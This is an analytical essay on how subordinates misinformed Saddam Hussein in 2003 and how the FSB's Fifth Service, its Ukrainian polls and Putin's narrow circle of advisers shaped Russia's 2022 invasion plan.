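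General Yahya, a retired admiral and former head of the navy, advised the commander of the central Euphrates region on ground fighting. In the city of Samawa, party leaders told him that they had 120,000 fighters. When he asked again after the bombing began, they said 30,000. He toured their positions and could not find even 3,000. The leaders said the missing men were at home or changing shifts. Yahya told the army chief of staff that the Americans could take the city without resistance, so at least one honest report went up the military chain. By 31 March he could see only about 200 fighters.

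Baghdad kept receiving reports of victories. On 21 March the southern command reported that the 11th Infantry Division had destroyed six American tanks, when most of the division's soldiers had already left. A militia called the Fedayeen Saddam claimed 42 tanks and 49 armoured personnel carriers near Karbala on 25 March. An air defence commander claimed more than 130 missiles, helicopters and aircraft. The information minister, Mohammed Saeed al-Sahaf, amused foreign journalists by announcing such victories, but he was largely repeating the party's reports from the field.

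Some of the false reports were partly true. On 28 March the central Euphrates headquarters reported that militiamen had stopped an American force heading for Diwaniyah and made it withdraw. The Americans did turn away, but their advance was a feint, and they had smashed the militia first. A party official in the city could have believed he had seen a victory, but a professional officer posted to the same area understood that the Americans were attacking and withdrawing to pin the Iraqis down while American convoys drove north.

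Saddam's belief that the main attack would come from Jordan was also based on misleading reports that Iraqis passed on without slanting them. On the first day of the war, Iraqi military intelligence recorded the loss of at least 34 monitoring stations, many of them near the Jordanian border, where American special forces were operating. On 24 March, Russian intelligence told him that the US 4th Infantry Division was on its way to attack through Jordan, when it was actually going to Kuwait.

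By 30 March Saddam was confident enough to turn down a ceasefire. His secretary told the foreign minister to inform France and Russia that Iraq was winning and would therefore accept only an unconditional American withdrawal. Iraq had already asked both countries, and China, not to support a ceasefire. American tanks were refuelling about 100 miles south of Baghdad. Saddam may have been posturing, but a ruler who expected to lose his capital within days would probably have welcomed a pause. Some bad news still reached him. According to his trade minister, Saddam told a meeting at around this time that Najaf was about to fall and that even the party was in trouble there.

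Qusay was making most of the operational decisions. On 2 April the defence minister brought him and the senior commanders an order from Saddam, who would be unavailable for two days. The minister said that the fighting in the south was an American trick and that they must move forces north-west to meet the real attack from Jordan. General Hamdani, whose corps was facing the Americans, told Qusay that the main attack was coming through Karbala.

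Qusay asked the others what they thought. The defence minister didn't know who was right but wanted to carry out the order. The army chief of staff said they must all be "100 percent with Saddam". Qusay followed the order. As the meeting broke up, Hamdani heard by phone that the Americans were already attacking the Qa'id bridge over the Euphrates. Most of the generals didn't believe it.

This account is Hamdani's own, and he is again its hero. He had made mistakes too, including mistaking the feint towards Diwaniyah for a major attack. But a Russian report that the foreign ministry sent Saddam on the same day supports him on the main point. It correctly placed the heaviest concentration of American troops near Karbala, though Qusay may not have seen it.

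On 6 April the defence ministry sent its units a memorandum saying "we are doing great" and reminding staff officers not to exaggerate the enemy's abilities. By then the Americans had reached Baghdad's airport and most of the army's headquarters no longer functioned. The ministry wrote the memorandum for subordinates, so it shows how the ministry discouraged honest reports but not what Saddam believed. Aziz, who saw Saddam that day, thought Saddam knew the regime was finished, but late that night Saddam was still giving orders to units that had ceased to exist.

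### Would accurate reports have saved him?

The Joint Center for Operational Analysis doubted that accurate information would have prevented the disaster, because Saddam trusted his own intuition too much to use it. His secretary, Abd Hamid Mahmud, disagreed. He told interrogators that Saddam was like a computer and made good decisions when he got good information. This is a convenient view for a loyal secretary, since it puts the blame on the reports rather than on Saddam. Mahmud also said that Saddam would lie awake over a problem until the answer came to him in a dream, which fits badly with this view.

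Aziz thought the army's lies about its own readiness led Saddam to badly overestimate how well he could deter an attack. This seems right about the part of Saddam's confidence that depended on the army. He expected heavy American casualties to end the war, and for that he needed an army that would stand and fight. An accurate account of its condition might have shaken him, but it would have done less to change his opinion of American willpower, which he had formed largely on his own.

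Even with a correct forecast, Saddam would have had few good choices. On 17 March Bush gave him 48 hours to leave Iraq. He could have gone, but nothing in his past suggests he would have.

Saddam could at least have mounted a better defence. On 23 March Hamdani asked for permission to destroy the Qa'id bridge, and Saddam refused. Hamdani had explosives placed on it anyway and ordered a colonel to blow it up when the Americans approached. Hamdani's chief of staff told the colonel to ignore the order, because the security services would kill Hamdani if the bridge was destroyed. Qusay finally agreed to the demolition on 2 April, shortly before the call came. The explosives damaged only one of the bridge's two spans, and the Americans crossed on the other. The defence minister thought that even a proper defence would not have stopped them and would only have increased the losses.

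## The FSB's assessment of Ukrainian resistance

Unlike Saddam, who forbade his intelligence officers to interpret America for him, Putin had a branch of the FSB, the Fifth Service, that briefed him on Ukrainian politics before the invasion. In *You Broke It, You Fix It*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, the Russian journalists Irina Borogan and Andrei Soldatov blame those briefings for much of the Kremlin's belief that it could easily subdue the country. Yet the service had also paid for opinion polls in Ukraine that gave it little reason to expect Russian troops to be welcomed.

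### The Fifth Service and its job

In Soviet times, the KGB's Fifth Service handled counterintelligence in the republics outside Russia. When the Soviet Union collapsed, the FSB kept the service's files and informants, and the service began spying on Ukrainians, whom it had previously watched as Soviet citizens, as foreigners. According to RUSI's *The Kaleidoscopic Campaigning of Russia's Special Services*, the service has two departments. One places officers in embassies and sets up safe houses. The other, the Department of Operational Information, tells handlers what information to get from their agents and writes the assessments of each target country.

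Colonel General Sergei Beseda ran the whole service, from 2009 according to Reuters' *Spy and diplomat head Russian team at Ukraine talks with US*, or from 2003 according to CEPA. He had joined the KGB in the late 1970s and served in Cuba and elsewhere. During the mass protests of early 2014 he was in Kyiv advising Viktor Yanukovych, Ukraine's pro-Russian president. Ukrainian officials say he urged Yanukovych to use deadly force. Yanukovych fled to Russia, and Beseda's officers spent the following years trying to get a friendly government back into power.

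The Ukraine section of his service was small until shortly before the invasion. RUSI's second study, *Preliminary Lessons from Russia's Unconventional Operations During the Russo-Ukrainian War* (Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds, 2023), concluded that the FSB had apparently been under orders since July 2021 to plan an occupation. The section became the Ninth Directorate, under Major General Igor Chumakov, and grew from about two dozen people to more than 200. Ukrainian officials instead told Miller and Belton of the Washington Post that the growth began in 2019 and took the unit from 30 officers to as many as 160 by the summer of 2021. Some of the early growth may therefore have been for ordinary meddling, which is how one Ukrainian security official understood it at the time.

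The FSB attracted recruits with bonuses and free housing beside its academy in Moscow. It assigned each recruit a part of Ukraine and told them to list the people there who would collaborate and those Russia would have to deal with. The directorate had to describe Ukrainian society, identify which agents Russia could rely on, and prepare a replacement government.

The same officers were planning the takeover and judging whether it would work, so an officer who reported that Ukrainians would fight was also reporting that his own department's operation would fail.

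### The agents and the government in waiting

Russian services prefer to recruit a few senior people in a target country, who then build their own networks. Many people in such a network don't know whom they are working for. A policeman might sell information to an official in another ministry, assume it is ordinary corruption, and never learn that the official takes orders from Moscow. In the autumn of 2021, according to Watling and colleagues, Russia's agents in Ukraine began taking short holidays in Turkey, Cyprus and Egypt, where their handlers gave them new instructions.

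Some of these agents were important. Ukrainian prosecutors accuse Oleh Kulinich, a general in Ukraine's security service, the SBU, of suppressing, on the eve of the invasion, a warning that Russian forces in Crimea were about to attack. They say he worked for Volodymyr Sivkovich, a former deputy head of Ukraine's national security council who had fled to Russia in 2014. Sivkovich seems to have reported directly to Chumakov.

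The agents' main task was to slow Ukraine's response. Officials were to stop answering messages, press President Zelensky to leave Kyiv, and advise local commanders not to waste lives against a stronger enemy. With no orders from the centre, each unit would have to decide alone whether to fight. Russian troops would hold the main cities within three days, before most units had decided.

After special forces seized parliament, Viktor Medvedchuk was to take charge of the political side of the plan. He led Ukraine's main pro-Russian party, and Putin is godfather to his youngest daughter. He and his allies would start a peace movement, pass resolutions urging surrender, and govern through parliament and the local councils. Regions that caused trouble would lose electricity and money. Medvedchuk had been under house arrest on treason charges since May 2021, so he depended on the invasion to free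 him.

Ukrainian officials told Miller and Belton that the FSB had lined up at least two governments in waiting. One centred on Yanukovych, whose plane landed in Belarus on 7 March 2022. Over the following week his security chief spoke three times to a senior officer in the FSB's Ukraine unit. The other gathered in south-eastern Ukraine and included Oleg Tsaryov, once a leading member of Yanukovych's party. In January the British government had named another candidate, the former member of parliament Yevhen Murayev. Murayev called the claim ridiculous, and Yanukovych's former prime minister dismissed the idea of a comeback as "total nonsense".

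The Ukrainian officials could not explain why Russia wanted two groups, though some guessed that Putin wanted a choice. The calls to Yanukovych's security chief are good evidence of contact with the FSB but weaker evidence of a pre-war plan, because by the time of the calls the quick takeover of Kyiv had already failed and the FSB could have been improvising.

The plan's worst flaw was that it was circular. The army prepared for little resistance because the agents were supposed to paralyse Ukraine, but most of the agents would help only once the army had arrived. On the first day, Ukrainian guards at the Chernobyl nuclear plant asked its head of security what to do. He advised them to surrender, and the Russians took the plant within two hours. Similar things happened across southern Ukraine, where Russian troops advanced quickly. Further north, the troops didn't reach their objectives,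 and many agents kept quiet or broke off contact.

### What the polls found

The Ninth Directorate commissioned surveys across Ukraine in February 2022. Ukrainian authorities showed the documents to Nick Reynolds and Jack Watling, who analysed them in RUSI's *Ukraine Through Russia's Eyes*, published as the invasion was beginning. Miller and Belton saw two other polls, which Ukrainian intelligence had obtained. Research and Branding, a firm close to the FSB, conducted the first in April 2021. Sivkovich ordered the second, from late January 2022, and received a 26-page document on it. Since he reported to the head of the Ninth Directorate, the January and February surveys may have been part of the same project.

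The Russian forecast was much more optimistic. Ukrainian News Agency's *Russia before invasion believed 90% of Ukrainians would welcome or reluctantly accept*, a summary of a Guardian article, reports that Western services obtained Russian estimates that nine in ten Ukrainians would actively support an occupation or reluctantly accept it.

| Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | How would you regard a further Russian advance? | 84% occupation, 2% liberation |
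| Late January 2022 | Are you ready to defend Ukraine if necessary? | 48% yes |
| February 2022 | Would you defend Ukraine? | 40% no |
| February 2022 | Could the army repel an invasion? | 51% yes |
| February 2022 | Whom do you trust? | Army 68%, president 27%, parliament 11%, political parties 8% |
| Before the invasion | Russian estimate of how many would support or reluctantly accept occupation | 90% |

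Neither RUSI nor Miller and Belton gave the sample sizes. This hardly matters for the national figures, because even with only 500 respondents the sampling error would be about four percentage points either way, far smaller than the gap between 84% and 2%. It matters more for comparisons between regions, because with 125 people in each of four regions, the error for a single region would be nearly nine points.

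The April 2021 result is the hardest to reconcile with hopes of a welcome, and an analyst who had seen it could not honestly have reported that Ukrainians in general wanted Russian troops to come. But people can call something an occupation and still do nothing about it, and the later surveys left more room to hope that Ukrainians would not resist. Ukrainian officials thought the 48% should have alarmed Moscow because it meant millions of people were ready to take up arms, but the FSB may have noticed that it was less than half.

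The February figures could also have encouraged the planners. About a fifth of respondents, or roughly half of the 40% who would not defend Ukraine, said they would "adapt and survive" in a war. People unwilling to fight were more common in the south and east, and the results in Kyiv were markedly different. The FSB seems to have taken these regional differences seriously, because it drew up occupation administrations for the regions east of the Dnieper and for Kyiv, but not for the rest of the west. Planners who expected 90% of the country to submit would have had less reason to leave that half out.

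The 90% estimate conflicts with the polls less than it seems to. Someone willing to join the army to keep the Russians out might still go to work and pay taxes after the army had lost, and would then count as reluctantly accepting occupation. That category is so broad that it would probably include most people under most occupations.

Even so, the Russian estimate should have been a warning. A tenth of Ukraine's population was about four million people, and Russia invaded with fewer than 200,000 troops, so by the Kremlin's own figures there would be about twenty active opponents for every soldier. European intelligence services had seen the same estimates and thought the Russian force was much too small to deal with that much resistance. This was one reason they doubted that Putin, whom they considered largely rational, would invade.

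Reynolds and Watling had no wish to please Putin, so their reading of the surveys helps show how easily an honest analyst could go wrong. They worried that the 51% who trusted the army to repel an invasion were far more confident than professional military analysts. They also thought Russia had a good chance of destroying the institutions Ukrainians trusted, and that the FSB had little evidence that people in the east would miss their politicians.

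But they also wrote that bombing usually makes people more determined to resist, and they called the occupation a major gamble. Two weeks later, Reynolds told RFE/RL for *Russian Officials Predicted A Quick Triumph In Ukraine* that the surveys contained "very good" information about opinion at the time, and that anyone who concluded from them that Ukrainians would welcome an invasion had "grossly misused" them. An honest analyst could therefore have used this data to forecast a quick Russian victory over the Ukrainian army, but could less easily have forecast a warm reception.

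### Exiles with plans for their return

According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's summary of the IStories investigation, the Fifth Service's key informants were Ukrainian officials who had fled to Russia. A former FSB officer said they fed Beseda fantasies to seem useful and get money. They also hoped to return to Ukraine and had already worked out which posts they would hold there. The SBU says a former defence minister, a former interior minister and one of its own former heads were among the exiles regularly helping the Russian services.

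Watling and colleagues agree that exiles in Moscow had an obvious motive to tell the Kremlin to proceed. But the exiles could also have given a misleading picture without lying, because they wanted to go home and most of them had left Ukraine in 2014, with few chances since then to see how it had changed.

Medvedchuk had even more to gain than the exiles, and he didn't need the FSB to reach the Kremlin. Officials citing monitored communications told Miller and Belton that he was in direct contact with Putin. They described him as the most prominent of the Kremlin allies promising that Zelensky's government would collapse and that Ukrainians would welcome Russian troops.

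Konstantin Zatulin, a Russian politician, also blamed the Kremlin's "inflated expectations" on allies like Medvedchuk. Zatulin said he had opposed using force. But he directs a research institute close to the FSB, which had argued in early 2021 that Russia had to regain control of Ukraine, so he had his own reasons to blame someone else.

Medvedchuk in effect gave Putin a way to get information about Ukraine without going through the FSB, but he was probably a poor check on the agency. Igor Kovalenko, one of the FSB's senior Ukraine officers, had for years handled politicians in Medvedchuk's party who were secretly on the Russian payroll. If Putin compared Medvedchuk's account with the FSB's, he would have found that they agreed, but this would have been weak confirmation because both came largely from the same circle of people.

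### Money for influence

Russia's intelligence services spent heavily in Ukraine. Ukrainian investigators allege that military intelligence, the GRU, paid the member of parliament Andriy Derkach $3–4 million a month to set up security firms that would help Russian troops control towns. The FSB also had a large payroll. Some of the people on it sabotaged Ukraine's defences, but others apparently kept the money and did nothing when the fighting began.

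Officers had a motive to exaggerate their agents' reliability, because admitting that agents were unreliable would have been a reason to cut the budget. It isn't known how many officers also claimed money for agents who did not exist. The closest thing to evidence is the accusation, reported in March 2022, that Beseda and his deputy had embezzled money meant for operations in Ukraine, but this could equally mean that they stole the pay of real agents.

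Many of the agents were real, but Russia had recruited most of them to influence a country at peace. Watling and colleagues give the example of a smuggler who carries packages over the border without worrying much about what is in them. When Russian aircraft start bombing his family's city, he may want nothing more to do with his employers. An officer could have counted his agents accurately, seen them obey for years, and still been wrong about what they would do in a war. He may also have overstated his influence only because he believed what his agents told him.

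### Analysts who looked mainly at leaders

An FSB officer told IStories that the Fifth Service was full of people who didn't know how to do the job, and that many people had refused to join it. He may have had a grudge, but the rapid expansion of the Ukraine unit lends his account some support, because there can't have been many experienced Ukraine specialists available to join it.

RUSI's deeper explanation is that the Russian services' main job is to change what people believe and do, and gathering facts comes second, so they are good at running operations and weak at analysis. Their reports usually describe ordinary people as having feelings but not acting politically on their own. In this view, only elites can turn those feelings into action.

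An analyst with this theory would find the February surveys encouraging. Hardly anyone trusted parliament or the parties, and only about a quarter trusted the president, so the analyst could conclude that replacing them all might not upset many people. The analyst would also expect the 48% who were ready to fight to become less willing once nobody was left in Kyiv to lead them. An analyst could therefore make a bad forecast from a fairly accurate poll without anyone altering a number.

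Some Ukrainians had also underestimated their own state. On the second day of the war, a Ukrainian security official began phoning his subordinates with orders, then hesitated because he feared they would not answer or had defected to the Russians. He was stunned to find them working more efficiently than he had ever seen.

### What the leadership wanted

The FSB had apparently been planning an occupation for seven months before the February surveys. The surveys came too late to have much influence on whether to invade, though they could help the planners choose which politicians to win over and which to remove. Reynolds, however, told RFE/RL that the surveys were part of the decision-making.

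Watling and colleagues think the services had orders to make an occupation possible by a certain date, not to judge whether it could succeed. An official with such an order doesn't need to hide his doubts, because nobody has asked for them. Andrei Kolesnikov of the Carnegie Moscow Center said that Russia's decision-makers lacked expertise on Ukraine and did not want any.

Fear made this worse. IStories's sources said that the intelligence agencies were afraid to give Putin a truthful overview and that he did not want to hear other opinions. People in that position will read an ambiguous poll the way their superior would like, and may well believe their own reading.

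### Did the service know?

The behaviour of the FSB's officers suggests that many of them didn't expect resistance. On 18 February, Kovalenko asked a subordinate about a flat in a Kyiv district overlooking the Dnieper, and received the address, phone numbers and code words for the informant who lived there. But Kovalenko ran agents, so his confidence is poor evidence of what Beseda or the people who had commissioned the polls thought.

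Western and Ukrainian officials made the opposite accusation when they told Miller and Belton that the FSB had the polls but still sent the Kremlin rosy assessments of how Ukrainians would react. A senior Western security official said the idea of troops walking over flowers "was an FSB exercise".

The polls show what the service could have known, at least for 2021. No report from Beseda to Putin has become public, so what the service told him is still unknown, and it is unclear whether the poll results reached the Kremlin accurately. The evidence that subordinates misinformed their leader is much stronger for the Iraqi air force's rewritten report, because General Hamdani described both versions.

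Reynolds and Watling noticed that Putin's televised address before the invasion dwelt on the failures of Ukrainian government in much the same terms as the surveys, which suggests that some of the results reached him. He may have received only the encouraging ones. But he had been making similar complaints about Ukraine for some time, so the resemblance could be a coincidence.

Officials may also have given fair warning and Putin overruled them. The BBC reported that the head of the SVR, not Beseda, requested the delay that Putin refused. According to Watling and colleagues, senior intelligence officials wanted to wait until the summer of 2022 because the unrest that was supposed to weaken Ukraine had not happened. The researchers could not explain why Moscow went ahead, and suggest that it may have been Putin's own strategic error.

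That advice was sound, and Putin was responsible for ignoring it. But no public evidence suggests that any of these officials told him Ukrainians would fight whenever he invaded.

The Fifth Service probably exaggerated its agents' influence in its reports, which served its officers' careers and budgets and fits the pattern that RUSI found across the Russian services. Its misreading of the Ukrainian public was probably more or less sincere. Ambiguous polls, a theory that discounted ordinary people, and a superior whose wishes everyone knew are enough to explain it. The April 2021 poll is the main reason to suspect that the service knowingly misreported public opinion.

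### What happened to Beseda

On 11 March 2022, Soldatov reported that Sergei Beseda, the head of the FSB's Fifth Service, and his deputy had been arrested on suspicion of embezzlement and of knowingly supplying bad information about Ukraine. He and Borogan later wrote for CEPA that Beseda was held under house arrest and then in Moscow's Lefortovo prison, though the authorities never acknowledged his detention.

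American officials doubted that Beseda had been punished. In August 2022 one of them told Miller and Belton that there was "pretty good reason to believe that he's still in the job". A Russian politician close to the FSB said the same. The Americans had seen nothing to suggest that any Russian spy chief, including the FSB's director, Alexander Bortnikov, had suffered such a punishment. According to Wikipedia's *Sergey Beseda*, the Ukrainian intelligence chief Kyrylo Budanov said in October 2023 that Beseda was still carrying out his duties.

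The two accounts are compatible if Beseda was in prison in the spring and back at work by August, but the claim that he was ever in prison depends on Soldatov's sources. In all the accounts, he kept his post for more than two years after the failure at Kyiv.

Borogan and Soldatov explain this by the official version of the war, in which the invasion had not failed and so there was nobody to punish. Putin also needed the FSB's leaders while he was fighting a war his regime depended on. At the end of 2022, Beseda's son Alexander took charge of the government department that oversees the secret services and the military.

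Others did face consequences for their mistakes. Zelensky removed the head of the SBU, his childhood friend Ivan Bakanov, in July 2022, after Ukrainian investigators found Russian agents in senior positions there. Medvedchuk went to Russia in a prisoner exchange, and a former adviser to a Ukrainian governor said that the Kremlin regarded him as a traitor who had taken the money and delivered nothing.

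Beseda left the Fifth Service in the summer of 2024. Ukrainska Pravda's *Chief of FSB unit gathering intelligence on Ukraine replaced* (2024) cites an IStories report that Alexei Komkov, from the FSB's counterintelligence service, succeeded him and that Beseda became an adviser to Bortnikov. CEPA describes the advisory post as largely ceremonial. Beseda was about 70, so the move looks more like retirement than punishment.

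In March 2025 Beseda co-led the Russian delegation in talks with the United States in Riyadh about ending the war. There were no news cameras in the hotel while he was there, unlike at the previous round, according to To Vima's *Putin's Secret Dealmaker Emerges From the Shadows in Ukraine Peace Talks*.

His old service has also survived. *Adapting to War* (2026), a report from the International Centre for Defence and Security in Estonia, found that the Fifth Service had lost opportunities for political intelligence in Ukraine but had kept key roles in running the occupied territories and had stepped up its operations elsewhere in Europe to disrupt military aid to Kyiv. Meanwhile, another branch of the FSB had been helping Putin purge senior officials from the Defence Ministry. An ambitious officer would learn from this that a wrong but welcome forecast need not end his career, especially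 if he works for the FSB, which carries out the arrests.

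## Who was consulted before Russia invaded

The Fifth Service could send the Kremlin its view of Ukraine, but most of Putin's senior officials had no occasion to send theirs because they didn't know he was planning a full-scale invasion. The fullest public account of who knew is a Guardian article that ran in Taiwan as Taipei Times' *The Phone Call* (2026). It draws on interviews about the months before the war with more than 100 insiders in Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe. Many of them spoke anonymously, and the information about Putin's side comes largely from Western intelligence officials and a few well-connected Russians.

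### A handful of people

The CIA never established when Putin decided to invade, but some of its analysts later settled on the first half of 2020. In those months Putin changed the constitution so that he could stay in power beyond 2024, and spent the early pandemic in seclusion, reading Russian history. That summer Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus, violently put down mass protests and became more dependent on Moscow, which made it easier for Russia to invade from Belarus. Around the same time, FSB officers poisoned Alexei Navalny, the one opposition politician who might have won mass support.

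The claim that Putin had decided by June 2020 relies on hindsight, and the dates don't quite fit. The Belarusian protests and the poisoning of Alexei Navalny both came that August, too late to have influenced a decision made by June, and both have explanations unrelated to Kyiv. As late as December 2021, American and British officials had a fairly clear picture of the war plan but no solid evidence that Putin had decided to use it. He may have chosen the goal in 2020 and left open whether to invade.

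Putin told very few people about his decision to invade, whenever he made it. The CIA estimated that only a handful of officials outside the military knew the details until very late. Officers in the General Staff's Main Operations Directorate, a close-knit unit under Colonel General Sergei Rudskoi, drafted the plan, while other top commanders knew nothing about it. Two Russian sources told the Guardian that Putin also kept the plan from his foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, from his spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, and from Dmitry Kozak, the deputy chief of staff who ran negotiations with Ukraine.

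Putin benefited from Kozak not knowing about the planned invasion. Kozak spoke often to Andriy Yermak, Zelensky's chief of staff, who was sure that Russia would not launch a big invasion. If Kozak encouraged that belief, he was probably sincere, which would have made him more convincing.

### The meeting of 21 February

Three days before the invasion, Putin gathered his Security Council, which includes the heads of the main ministries, the security services and both houses of parliament. Russian television showed much of the meeting. The official question was whether to recognise the independence of the Donetsk and Luhansk "people's republics", the parts of eastern Ukraine's Donbas region that Russia had in effect occupied since 2014. The Kremlin's transcript, *Security Council meeting* (2022), has thirteen speakers besides Putin.

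| Speaker | What Putin asked for | Answer on recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Sergei Lavrov, foreign minister | A report on talks with the US and NATO; later, his opinion | Yes |
| Dmitry Kozak, deputy chief of staff | A report on the Donbas peace talks | None |
| Alexander Bortnikov, FSB director | A report on refugees and the border; later, his opinion | Yes |
| Sergei Shoigu, defence minister | A report on the fighting in the Donbas; later, his opinion | Yes |
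| Dmitry Medvedev, the council's deputy chairman | His opinion | Yes, unless things improved, which he didn't expect |
| Vyacheslav Volodin, speaker of the lower house | His opinion | Yes |
| Valentina Matviyenko, speaker of the upper house | Her opinion | Yes |
| Nikolai Patrushev, the council's secretary | His opinion | Yes, after a last offer to Washington |
| Mikhail Mishustin, prime minister | His opinion, then whether he backed parliament's appeal | Yes, if there was no progress |
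| Sergei Naryshkin, head of foreign intelligence (SVR) | His opinion, then a plain yes or no | Yes, eventually |
| Vladimir Kolokoltsev, interior minister | His opinion | Yes, with wider borders |
| Igor Shchegolev, regional envoy | His opinion, standing in for all the envoys | Yes |
| Viktor Zolotov, head of the National Guard | His opinion | Yes, and Russia should go further |

Putin did not ask anyone what would happen if Russia attacked Kyiv. Shoigu reported that Ukraine had 59,300 troops and 345 tanks near the Donbas and didn't mention Russia's own forces. Mishustin said that his government had spent months preparing for the economic consequences of recognition. Medvedev, who as president had recognised two breakaway regions of Georgia in 2008, argued that Western countries would eventually tire of the dispute and ask to resume talks, as they had then. His forecast was reasonable for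 recognition but a poor one for a war against the whole of Ukraine.

The only open disagreement was about a delay of two or three days. Patrushev proposed giving Washington that long to stop the fighting in the Donbas, though he was convinced it would refuse. Naryshkin agreed, adding that otherwise Russia must take the decision under discussion. Putin asked what "otherwise" meant. Naryshkin said he would support recognition, and Putin told him to speak plainly. Naryshkin then said he supported making the two republics part of Russia. Putin replied that they were not discussing that, and Naryshkin finally said he supported recognition.

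A Russian insider told the Guardian that Naryshkin had information about Ukraine that didn't match what everyone else was saying, but was too weak to press it. He may also have known about the larger plan and lost track of which part was public. Earlier in the same speech he had said that the US State Department invented the idea that Russia planned to invade. If he had already asked Putin to postpone the invasion, as RUSI reported, that televised statement was a lie.

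The speakers' televised remarks are therefore poor evidence of what they knew. Lavrov told the council that he would meet the American secretary of state in Geneva on 24 February, which turned out to be the day Russia invaded. That fits the Guardian's report that he did not know about the plan, but he would have said the same if he had been helping to hide it.

### Advice or endorsement

Putin told the council that he had not discussed the matter with anyone in advance, because he wanted their opinions "without any prior preparation". This is a reasonable method, close to what Hanson thought a boss who wanted honest estimates would do. But Putin had opened the meeting with a speech about Ukraine's bad faith and the danger it posed to Russia, so everyone knew his opinion before giving their own. They then answered one at a time, on camera, in front of colleagues who had just agreed with Putin.

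When Putin came to his regional envoys, he called on Shchegolev and said he would assume the others held roughly the same view, though they were free to add something. A leader can get his envoys' endorsement this way, but he learns little about what they think.

Mark Galeotti, a specialist on Russia's security services, thought it clear that Putin had already decided to recognise the Donetsk and Luhansk republics. He called Putin's Security Council an echo chamber in *The Personal Politics of Putin's Security Council Meeting* (2022). That evening Putin recognised both republics and ordered troops into them, according to Security Council Report (2022), an organisation that follows the UN Security Council.

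The insider who spoke to the Guardian said Putin wanted everyone to be seen taking part in the decision. This would be a sensible precaution for a ruler who fears his colleagues, because an official who has said yes on national television can't easily claim later that he opposed the war. But the twelve endorsements gave Putin almost no information about whether he was right, since he would have got them either way.

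It isn't clear how much the members knew about what they were endorsing. *The fall of 'Putin's point man'* (Pertsev, 2025) reports that a source close to the Putin administration told Meduza, a Russian outlet in exile, that all of them realised Putin was deciding on all-out war. The Guardian's source said that most of the elite still didn't know whether he planned a limited operation in the Donbas or something bigger. If the Guardian's source is right, the members were sharing responsibility for a war without knowing how big it would be.

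### Dmitry Kozak's objection

Kozak had worked with Putin since the 1990s, when both were officials in St Petersburg. The journalist Vladimir Solovyov pointed out in *Why Putin No Longer Needs Negotiator in Chief Dmitry Kozak* (2025) that Kozak was the only speaker in the transcript who didn't back recognition or annexation. When Kozak strayed from the peace talks, Putin steered him back. At the end, Kozak offered to say whether Russia should annex the Donbas and what would follow, "because this is a very serious problem". Putin told him to confine himself to the negotiations.

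Putin asked Kozak, his best-informed official on Ukraine, only about points on which they agreed, and Kozak's answers helped Putin's case. Kozak accused Ukraine of lying and said it would never carry out the Minsk agreements, the 2015 deal meant to return the Donbas to Ukraine with a special status. Putin later cited him as proof that the talks had reached a dead end.

Accounts of what Kozak said off camera come from six Russian friends of his who spoke to The New York Times, and Charter 97's *NYT* (2025) summarises their story. By their telling, he wrote Putin a long memo before the war on its likely consequences, warning that Sweden and Finland might join NATO. In a closed part of the February meeting he said that Ukrainians would resist, that sanctions would be harsh and that Russia's position in the world would get much worse. Putin sent most of the officials out and had Kozak repeat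 his arguments, then dismissed everyone else and asked him why he was opposed.

The Guardian's source, also close to Kozak, agrees that Kozak objected, and says he argued on strategic rather than moral grounds. But the source also says Kozak fully realised that an invasion was coming only on the day of the meeting, which is hard to reconcile with a memo written beforehand. Kozak may have feared a war for months without knowing that Putin had decided on one. Solovyov notes that Kozak rushed to broker a settlement in Moldova's breakaway region of Transnistria while Russian troops were massing. Kozak hoped it would serve as a model for Ukraine, and his haste suggests that he suspected a war was coming.

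Some writers doubt the whole story. Morozov (2025), in The Moscow Times, calls Kozak's disapproval a rumour. The blogger Larry Johnson, in *NY Times Weirdly Publishing a Bizarre Propaganda Piece About Putin*, asks why a man who defied Putin kept his job for three and a half years. According to Kozak's friends, he defied Putin again on 25 February, when he refused an order to demand Ukraine's surrender and said he was ready to be arrested or shot. But he then passed the demand on while Putin listened in silence. Three people close to the Russian leadership separately told Reuters that Kozak had struck a provisional deal with Kyiv to keep Ukraine out of NATO, and that Putin turned it down (The New Arab, *Putin rejected Ukraine peace deal recommended by his aide at the beginning*).

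Johnson's objection is weaker than it looks, because Putin did punish Kozak. He gave Kozak's Ukrainian responsibilities to a rival, Sergei Kiriyenko, who then took over the rest of Kozak's work piece by piece until Kozak resigned in September 2025. Kozak, an old friend of Putin's, could perhaps expect a punishment that light, but Naryshkin, who had just stammered on national television, might not have expected the same.

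If the friends are right, Kozak is the only senior official known to have told Putin that Ukrainians would fight. In that case, Putin disregarded an accurate warning, and the error was his own, not the result of distorted information. But Kozak gave the spoken warning three days before the attack, when the troops were already in place, and the public doesn't know when Putin received the memo.

### What secrecy did to the plan

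The invasion plan was kept secret even from very senior army officers. RUSI's researchers found that deputy chiefs of the General Staff learned of it only a few days before the invasion began, according to the Russian investigative outlet The Insider. The account carried by Geopolitic.ro says most of Russia's senior leaders found out between several days and a few hours ahead. Many units received their orders hours before they crossed the border, and some soldiers arrived in Ukrainian towns with unloaded weapons. Some captured soldiers said they had expected an exercise, or a mission only in the Donbas, according to The Washington Post's *Nine ways Russia botched its invasion of Ukraine*.

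A general who hears on Monday about a war that starts on Thursday can still move his troops, but he has no time to check whether they have enough fuel and spare parts for the route, or to get more. The foreign ministry could have estimated how Europe would react to an attack on Kyiv, but its minister apparently didn't know there would be one. Leaving out Peskov probably didn't harm the plan, since a spokesman would have had little to add.

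The Guardian blames the tiny circle of people consulted for an overconfident plan that no intelligence professional with real knowledge of Ukraine had criticised. This is slightly overstated, because the FSB's Ukraine directorate had been working on the occupation for months, though it was hardly a neutral critic of its own plan.

Russia's planners expected to control most of Ukraine within days, and nobody challenged that assumption. They wanted the power grid and mobile networks for the occupation, so they left them largely intact, and Ukrainians used them to organise their defence. An outsider with no stake in the plan might have asked what would happen if the war lasted a month.

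A ruler who needs surprise can still have good reason to consult only a few people. Suppose each official who reads a fatally flawed plan has a 10% chance of spotting the flaw and a 1% chance of leaking the plan. With five readers, the chance that someone spots the flaw is 41% and the chance of a leak is 5%. With fifty, someone will almost certainly spot the flaw, but the chance of a leak rises to about 40%.

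Secrecy was less useful after Burns told Patrushev that Washington knew about the plan, but it still had some use because Kyiv and most European governments didn't believe the American warnings.

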